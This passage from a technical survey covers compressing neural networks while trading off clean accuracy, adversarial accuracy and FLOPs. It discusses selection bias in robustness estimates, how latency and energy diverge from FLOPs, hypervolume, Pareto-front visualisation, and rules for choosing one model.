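With $\tau = 2$ points and 500 images, a model measured at 52% probably has about 48%. More than half of its apparent lead is luck. With 10,000 images the estimate is 51.6%. (The errors are not quite independent in practice, because candidates usually face the same images. An easy set of images raises all their scores together, which distorts the ranking less than separate errors would.)

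Testing on more images does not remove the errors of the attack itself. Among equally robust models, the one on which PGD most often misses adversarial examples gets the highest score, so a search tends to pick models whose robustness PGD overestimates. In the invented example above, P led under PGD only because PGD overstated its adversarial accuracy by six points. Models selected by a long search may therefore lose more accuracy under AutoAttack than an average candidate would.

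The final models should be tested with a stronger attack, on images that were not used in the search. The search can use images held back from the training set, and the designer can then run AutoAttack once on the full test set. The designer should use these new results, not those from the search, to identify the undominated models. Picking the best of ten equally good models from the new results still slightly overstates that model's adversarial accuracy, by about 0.8 points on 10,000 images.

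Published work varies in how carefully it separates model selection from evaluation. *ARMOR* (2026) shrinks adversarially trained classifiers of radar images by removing one channel at a time. After each removal, it measures accuracy under 20-step PGD on a small set of images, and it stops when that accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value. Every saved model has passed this noisy check, so its score is probably a little too high. The method later fine-tunes and quantises the saved models and measures them again on a validation set, but it uses the same attack, so this would not correct any overestimate of robustness caused by a weakness in PGD. *Task-Aware Hybrid QUBO Optimization for Structured Neural Network Pruning* (2026) separates its data more strictly, using no test images to choose settings or pruning masks, but its experiments concern image denoising and include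 no adversarial attack.

### FLOPs, weights, time and energy

Two layers with the same number of FLOPs can need different amounts of storage and working memory. The example layer from earlier, with 3×3 filters, 64 input and output channels and a 32×32 map, needs 37,748,736 MACs. A layer with 3×3 filters, 128 input and output channels and a 16×16 map needs the same number. The second layer has four times as many weights (147,456 compared with 36,864), so it takes more storage, but it produces half as many output values, so it needs less working memory.

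Networks with equal FLOPs may differ in latency, the time a device needs to process an input. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, timed single convolutional layers on an RTX 4090 graphics card. At equal FLOPs, layers with larger maps and fewer channels ran faster, because the card can process positions on a map in parallel more easily than channels. In one case, a layer with 150 channels ran faster than a layer with 100 channels and the same filter size, even though it required more than twice the FLOPs.

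Latency also rose in steps as the number of output channels increased. With 3×3 filters and a 100×100 map, the largest jumps came at 101, 192, 257, 385 and 513 channels, and layers whose channel count was a multiple of 4 ran 17–20% faster than the others. Pruning such a layer from 256 channels to 255 would lower its FLOPs by 0.4% but probably make it slower.

The hardware model in *ARMOR* shows how steps like these can arise. It describes a chip that computes up to $N$ output channels at once, so a layer with $C$ output channels needs $\lceil C/N \rceil$ passes ($C/N$ rounded up). With $N = 32$, layers with 64 and 33 channels both need two passes. Pruning from 64 channels to 33 therefore removes almost half the layer's FLOPs but saves almost no time, while removing one more channel, to 32, halves the time. If the 64-channel version is more accurate than the 33-channel one, a front drawn with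 FLOPs would keep both, but on this chip the 64-channel version is probably better.

Whole networks show the same mismatch. *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025) measures three object detectors before and after structured pruning, on a server processor and an older graphics card. The table shows how much pruning reduced each quantity.

| Detector | FLOPs | Weights | Processor latency | Graphics card latency |
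|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 42% | 70% | 36% | 29% |
| GFL | 49% | 70% | 35% | 30% |
| YOLOX-S | 62% | 75% | 34% | 17% |

YOLOX-S lost the largest share of its FLOPs but gained the least speed on both devices. It was already the smallest of the three detectors, and a small network may leave much of a graphics card idle, in which case removing more work saves little time. All three kept roughly their original accuracy on ordinary images. None was tested under attack, but an attack would not affect the timings.

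#### Why scattered zeros save little time

Unstructured pruning has the widest gap between the FLOPs it saves in theory and the time it saves on a device. A graphics card multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once, including any zeros, so setting weights to zero doesn't save time by itself. To skip the zeros, a program has to store the position of every remaining weight and fetch the matching inputs from scattered places in memory. *HQP* (2026) notes that memory speed often limits the gain, and that unstructured sparsity brings little or no speed-up with TensorRT, a standard program for running networks on Nvidia hardware.

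Special software can recover part of the saving on ordinary processors. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) reports the speed of the language model LLaMA-2-7B running on a 36-core processor using an engine built for sparse networks.

| Sparsity | Latency | Measured speed-up | Speed-up if time followed FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 206 ms | – | – |
| 40% | 179 ms | 1.2× | 1.7× |
| 50% | 114 ms | 1.8× | 2× |
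| 80% | 64 ms | 3.2× | 5× |

FLOPs are a fair guide to the speed of an unstructured sparse network only when the designer knows that the device has software that skips zero weights. Without it, *HARP*'s 99%-sparse networks could take nearly as long to run on a standard graphics card as the originals.

#### Energy and memory

Nguyen and Pan (2026), in *CARB*, measured 13,419 configurations of ResNet-style networks, varying depth, width, image size, batch size (the number of images processed together) and precision. The table gives the correlation of three quantities with their measurements on an RTX 5090, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

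| Quantity | Energy | Latency | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Number of weights | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Largest set of activations | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

FLOPs predict energy and latency much better than the number of weights does, so a trade-off front plotted against the number of weights may be badly misleading about speed. But the correlation of 0.9 comes from networks that vary enormously in size, so it does not mean that FLOPs can rank two pruned networks that differ by 10%.

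Latency is not a reliable substitute for energy either. Large batches that kept the card busy used 35.4 times as much energy as small batches that loaded it lightly, but took only 11.2 times as long. Energy per FLOP was about six times higher for batches of 1–4 images than for batches of 17–64, which matters for a camera or car that must process each image as it arrives.

#### Putting measured latency into the search

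Searches use FLOPs mainly because they are quick to compute. Huai, Kong and colleagues (2024) note in *EvoLP* that one latency measurement on a real device can take several minutes. At three minutes each, measuring 2,000 candidates would take 100 hours. Their method times a few thousand single layers, which takes a few hours, and trains a small network to predict the latency of any layer. During compression, it occasionally measures the latency of the whole network and uses the result to correct its predictions. For pruned ResNets on one small graphics processor, 99.9% of its predictions were within 5% of the true latency, but for MobileNets on another, only 69.5% were.

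*PruneNAS* (Sah, Chhabra and colleagues, 2026) uses a table instead. It prunes one group of layers at a time, records how much each version saves in MACs or in latency measured on the device, and uses a solver to choose the combination that meets the budget with the smallest estimated loss of accuracy. Adding up the savings is exact for the weights and MACs of independent layers but only approximate for latency, because it misses effects such as the time needed to move data between layers.

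A search can also optimise measured latency directly. *Multi-objective evolutionary optimization for hardware-aware neural network pruning* (KeAi, 2024) presents HAMP, an evolutionary method that uses latency and memory feedback from the hardware itself, and tests it on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for running neural networks. HAMP's objectives are latency, memory and accuracy on ordinary inputs, so adversarial accuracy would have to be a fourth.

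If measuring every candidate takes too long, the designer can use FLOPs during the search and time only the archived models on the target device. Timing fifty models at three minutes each takes two and a half hours. If the target device is not available, measurements on another device may still rank the models correctly. Nguyen and Pan found that networks with high latency and energy use on an RTX 5090 also had high latency and energy use on an RTX 3080, although no single multiplier converted one card's latency or energy into the other's. Both are Nvidia graphics cards, so the ranking may not hold on a phone.

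## Presenting the set of models and choosing one

After the final tests, a designer may have fifty undominated models, each with a clean accuracy, an adversarial accuracy and a FLOPs count. A page has only two dimensions, so any plot of these models leaves out some information.

### Projections, colour, slices and tables

A projection is a scatter plot of two objectives that ignores the third. A model that looks dominated in a projection may not be. Three models from the invented archive used earlier show why:

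| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | GFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 76% | 42% | 0.10 |
| M5 | 79% | 45% | 0.16 |
| M6 | 83% | 48% | 0.27 |

In a plot of clean against adversarial accuracy, M6 scores higher than the other two models on both axes, but those two need fewer FLOPs, so all three are on the Pareto front.

A model can look dominated in all three two-objective plots even when no other model beats it on all three objectives. Suppose model X has 80% clean accuracy, 45% adversarial accuracy and 0.20 GFLOPs, model Y has 81%, 40% and 0.18, and model Z has 77%, 46% and 0.18. M6 beats X on both accuracies, Y beats it on clean accuracy and FLOPs, and Z beats it on adversarial accuracy and FLOPs, but none of them beats it on all three. A program should therefore work out dominance from all three numbers and mark the undominated models in each plot.

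Conversely, a model on the edge of one projection may do badly on the missing objective, as *Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization of Large-Diameter Si Floating-Zone Crystal Growth* (2025) points out. *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships* (2025) gives a three-objective example where a conflict is obvious on one pair of axes but hidden on another. In the table above, the two accuracies rise together, and the conflict appears only when FLOPs are on one axis.

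Poyatos and colleagues draw the front of MO-EvoPruneDeepTL as a three-dimensional scatter plot with its projections. The three objectives are clean accuracy, number of active neurons and detection of unfamiliar images. The plots show that most models have few active neurons and score high on the other two objectives, and that accuracy and detection both need a minimum number of neurons. But a point's depth is hard to judge on a flat page, and the projections include only the best 10% of models on each objective, so they leave out much of the middle of the front. Merging ten runs into one front also hides how much the runs differ.

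The main plots in ProARD show clean against adversarial accuracy for 2,000 subnets from each of two ways of training the supernet. They make the advantage of progressive training obvious, but they leave out FLOPs. The paper also mentions a narrower subnet that is nearly as accurate as the largest one on both measures. The two would almost overlap in such a plot, although the narrower one has fewer weights.

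Colour can add the third objective back to the plot, for example with pale dots for low FLOPs and dark dots for high FLOPs. *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation* (Gao, Nie and Li, 2019) also describes using dot size. Readers can then tell a low-FLOPs model from a high-FLOPs one, but not 0.16 GFLOPs from 0.18. ProARD's plots already use colour for the training method, so FLOPs would need another marking.

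A slice shows only the models within a FLOPs limit, plotted by clean and adversarial accuracy. Several slices, say at 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30 GFLOPs, show how much accuracy improves with each increase in the budget. ProARD has one such plot, which compares the first generation of the search with the last. It shows that the search improved both accuracies, but it covers only one budget, given as "less than 2000" with no unit. The search ranked these subnets by predicted accuracy, so gaps of under one percentage point between neighbouring dots may not be real.

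A parallel coordinate plot gives each objective its own vertical axis and draws each model as a line across them. If the FLOPs axis has low values at the top, the lines of M4, M5 and M6 all cross between the adversarial accuracy and FLOPs axes, which indicates that these two objectives conflict. With fifty models, the lines are hard to tell apart. Gao and colleagues compared six ways of drawing a front, including this one, and found that none shows it completely.

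A plain table gives exact numbers, so a reader can check whether one model dominates another, but it works only for a few models. Sorting the rows by FLOPs shows how accuracy changes as computation increases. ProARD's results table lists weights, clean accuracy and accuracy under two attacks, but not FLOPs, so a reader has to rely on the text for the claim that the compared networks have equal FLOPs.

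### Hypervolume

Hypervolume reduces a whole archive to one number, usually to compare two searches. It is the volume of the region that the archive dominates, bounded by a reference point that is worse than the models on every objective. With reference point $(c_0, a_0, f_0)$ for clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and FLOPs, the hypervolume of an archive $S$ is

$$H(S) = \mathrm{volume}\Big(\bigcup_{m \in S} [c_0, c_m] \times [a_0, a_m] \times [f_m, f_0]\Big).$$

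Each point in this region is a set of requirements that at least one model in the archive meets. For example, M5 meets the requirements of at least 78% clean accuracy, at least 40% adversarial accuracy and at most 0.20 GFLOPs.

The boxes overlap, so adding up their volumes would count some of the space twice. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, describe a method that avoids this by cutting the region into slices along one objective. For M4, M5 and M6 and a reference point of 70% clean accuracy, 30% adversarial accuracy and 0.56 GFLOPs, the slices are:

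| GFLOPs | Models available | Area | Thickness | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10–0.16 | M4 | 6 × 12 = 72 | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| 0.16–0.27 | M4, M5 | 9 × 15 = 135 | 0.11 | 14.85 |
| 0.27–0.56 | M4, M5, M6 | 13 × 18 = 234 | 0.29 | 67.86 |

In each slice, the rectangle of the most accurate available model contains the others, so its area is the area of the slice. The total is 87.03. Without M5, the area of the middle slice falls to 72 and the total to 80.10, so M5 contributes 6.93.

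If every model in one archive is matched or beaten by a model in another, and the reverse is not true, the better archive has the larger hypervolume. When each archive is better in some places, the result can depend on the reference point. In an example from *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020), one set loses by 11 to 19 with one reference point and wins by 96 to 94 with a more distant one. The same happens if the designer can keep only two of the three invented models:

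| How hypervolume is measured | M4 and M6 | M5 and M6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference 70%, 30%, 0.56 GFLOPs | 80.10 | 82.71 |
| Reference 60%, 20%, 0.56 GFLOPs | 246.60 | 239.01 |
| Reference 70%, 30%, 0.56 GFLOPs, logarithm of FLOPs | 105.2 | 104.8 |

Moving the accuracy references further away makes the differences in accuracy relatively smaller, so M4's low FLOPs have more influence on the choice. A logarithmic scale also favours M4 because it widens the gaps between small FLOPs counts.

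Counting FLOPs in millions instead of billions multiplies every hypervolume by 1,000 but doesn't change their ranking, as long as the reference point changes too. Guerreiro and colleagues call hypervolume independent of scaling in this sense. *Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives* (2023), however, calls it extremely sensitive to poor scaling. Both can be right, because taking a logarithm or normalising each archive separately does more than change units.

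According to *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), a common rule places the reference point beyond the worst values on the front by a tenth of each objective's range. For the invented archive, that gives 75.3%, 41.4% and 0.287 GFLOPs, and M5's share of the hypervolume rises from 8% to 60%. A published hypervolume is therefore hard to interpret without its reference point and axes.

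Hypervolume can make a large practical difference look small. In *A Structure-Agnostic Multi-Objective Evolutionary Weight-Sharing Compression Framework for Deep Neural Networks*, Khosrowshahli, Rahnamayan and Ombuki-Berman (2026) compress networks by making many weights share one stored value. They compute hypervolume from clean error and compressed size as a percentage of the original. On CIFAR-10, allowing a one-point loss of clean accuracy, their ResNet-18 is 20.8 times smaller than the original, and one compressed by K-means clustering is 7.4 times smaller. The two methods' hypervolumes, 0.917 and 0.871, differ little because 4.8% and 13.5% of the original size are close together on a scale from 0 to 100%.

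Hypervolume also needs to be computed on data that was not used to select the models. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind the Gap* that models on the validation front may be dominated on the test set, which makes it unclear how to score the search that found them.

### Rules for choosing one model

The simplest rule for choosing a model is a hard limit on computation. With a limit of 0.20 GFLOPs, only M4 and M5 remain, and M5 has higher clean and adversarial accuracy. If no remaining model is best on both, the designer also needs to set a minimum for one of the two.

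Another rule is to set the largest accuracy loss the designer will accept relative to the uncompressed model. Suppose that model has 84% clean accuracy, 50% adversarial accuracy and 0.56 GFLOPs. If the designer accepts a loss of three points on each accuracy, M6 is the smallest model allowed and saves 52% of the FLOPs. Accepting five points allows M5, which saves 71%.

It helps to try several tolerances before settling on one. Khosrowshahli and colleagues list the most compressed model within each tolerated loss of clean accuracy. For their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the averages over five searches are:

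| Tolerated loss | Times smaller than the original |
|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 16.4 |
| 0.5 points | 20.5 |
| 1 point | 20.8 |
| 2 points | 21.5 |
| 5 points | 21.7 |

Accepting a loss of half a point instead of a quarter gives a much smaller network, but going from half a point to five points adds only 6% to the compression ratio. The 0.5-point model is close to a knee point, where a small improvement in any objective requires a large loss in at least one other.

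That definition is informal, and Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2025), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, say that no quantitative definition is widely accepted. The existing rules can disagree, as they do for M4, M5 and M6 when we consider only clean accuracy and FLOPs, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One rule draws a line between the two extreme models, M4 and M6, and picks the model that lies furthest beyond it, which is M5. Another tries every weighting of the two objectives and picks the model that wins most often. This rule picks M6, which wins for 47% of the weightings, compared with 45% for M4 and 8% for M5.

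The front bends only slightly at M5, where the gain in clean accuracy per 0.01 GFLOPs falls from 0.50 points (M4 to M5) to 0.36 (M5 to M6). Giovannelli and colleagues note that most current methods may return a model from the middle of the front even if the trade-off there is unremarkable. Their method looks for the point where the largest local rate of exchange between objectives is smallest. It needs first and second derivatives, which a search over channel counts does not supply. Choosing a model at the knee also leaves out the device's limits, so the model may still be too slow for the job.

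### ORBITAL and small differences

*ORBITAL*, the method for brain-signal classifiers described earlier, uses the tolerated-loss rule. It tests eight widths, including full width, and retrains each narrowed network both on clean signals and with TRADES. It screens the candidates with a 20-step PGD attack, then tests the selected networks with four stronger attacks.

With tolerances of three percentage points for clean accuracy and two for adversarial accuracy, the rule selects S10, which has 13.24% fewer weights than the full model, 55.32% clean accuracy and 22.22% adversarial accuracy. The smaller S25 reached 23.06% adversarial accuracy, compared with 21.27% for the full model, but its clean accuracy fell just outside the tolerance.

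S25's lead over the full model is not statistically significant ($p = 0.57$). S25 resisted the attack where the full model failed on 7.25% of the signals, and the reverse happened on 5.47%. The comparison is also uneven, because only S25 had TRADES training. With TRADES, the full-width network gained 3.42 points, which puts it 1.63 points above S25 ($p = 0.098$). The adversarial training therefore explains the apparent benefit of compression. TRADES raised S25's adversarial accuracy by 6.74 points compared with retraining on clean signals ($p = 0.0039$). This is the lowest value the test can give with nine people, so all nine improved.

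A difference of one or two points in accuracy between neighbouring models on a front is weak evidence that one is better. The designer can compare the models on the same inputs, repeat the training with different random seeds, and treat differences within the noise as ties. If two models tie on both clean and adversarial accuracy, the one with fewer FLOPs is the natural choice. But a non-significant difference does not prove that two models are equally accurate, especially with data from only nine people. If a real loss of two points would matter, the designer needs more data before assuming a tie.

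The savings also need to be large enough to matter. On a small Nvidia computer, S25 used 25.10% fewer MACs than the full model but only 5.35% less energy, and it was barely faster. S50 used 16.20% less energy and was 8.00% faster, but its clean accuracy was 7.56 points lower.

### Using several models together

A designer can also combine models from one front into an ensemble. Poyatos and colleagues group models with similar scores and take the majority vote. On synthetic images of hand gestures, models with about 90% accuracy reached almost 96% together. In detecting unfamiliar images, one group reached an AUROC of almost 95%, compared with 87% for its best member.

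Much of this gain recovers what pruning had lost, since the unpruned network had 95.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 93.4%. The extra computation is small here because all the members share frozen convolutional layers, which run only once per image. Networks with different channels in every layer cannot share computation this way. Four such networks the size of M5 would need 0.64 GFLOPs, more than the 0.56 of the invented uncompressed network. A fair test therefore compares an ensemble with a single model of the same total FLOPs.

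Poyatos and colleagues did not test their ensembles under attack. An attacker who knows all the members can look for one change to an input that fools most of them, and networks pruned from the same original may share weaknesses. The members' separate scores do not show how accurate the combined vote will be under attack, so a designer who wants an ensemble for its adversarial accuracy should attack the vote directly.
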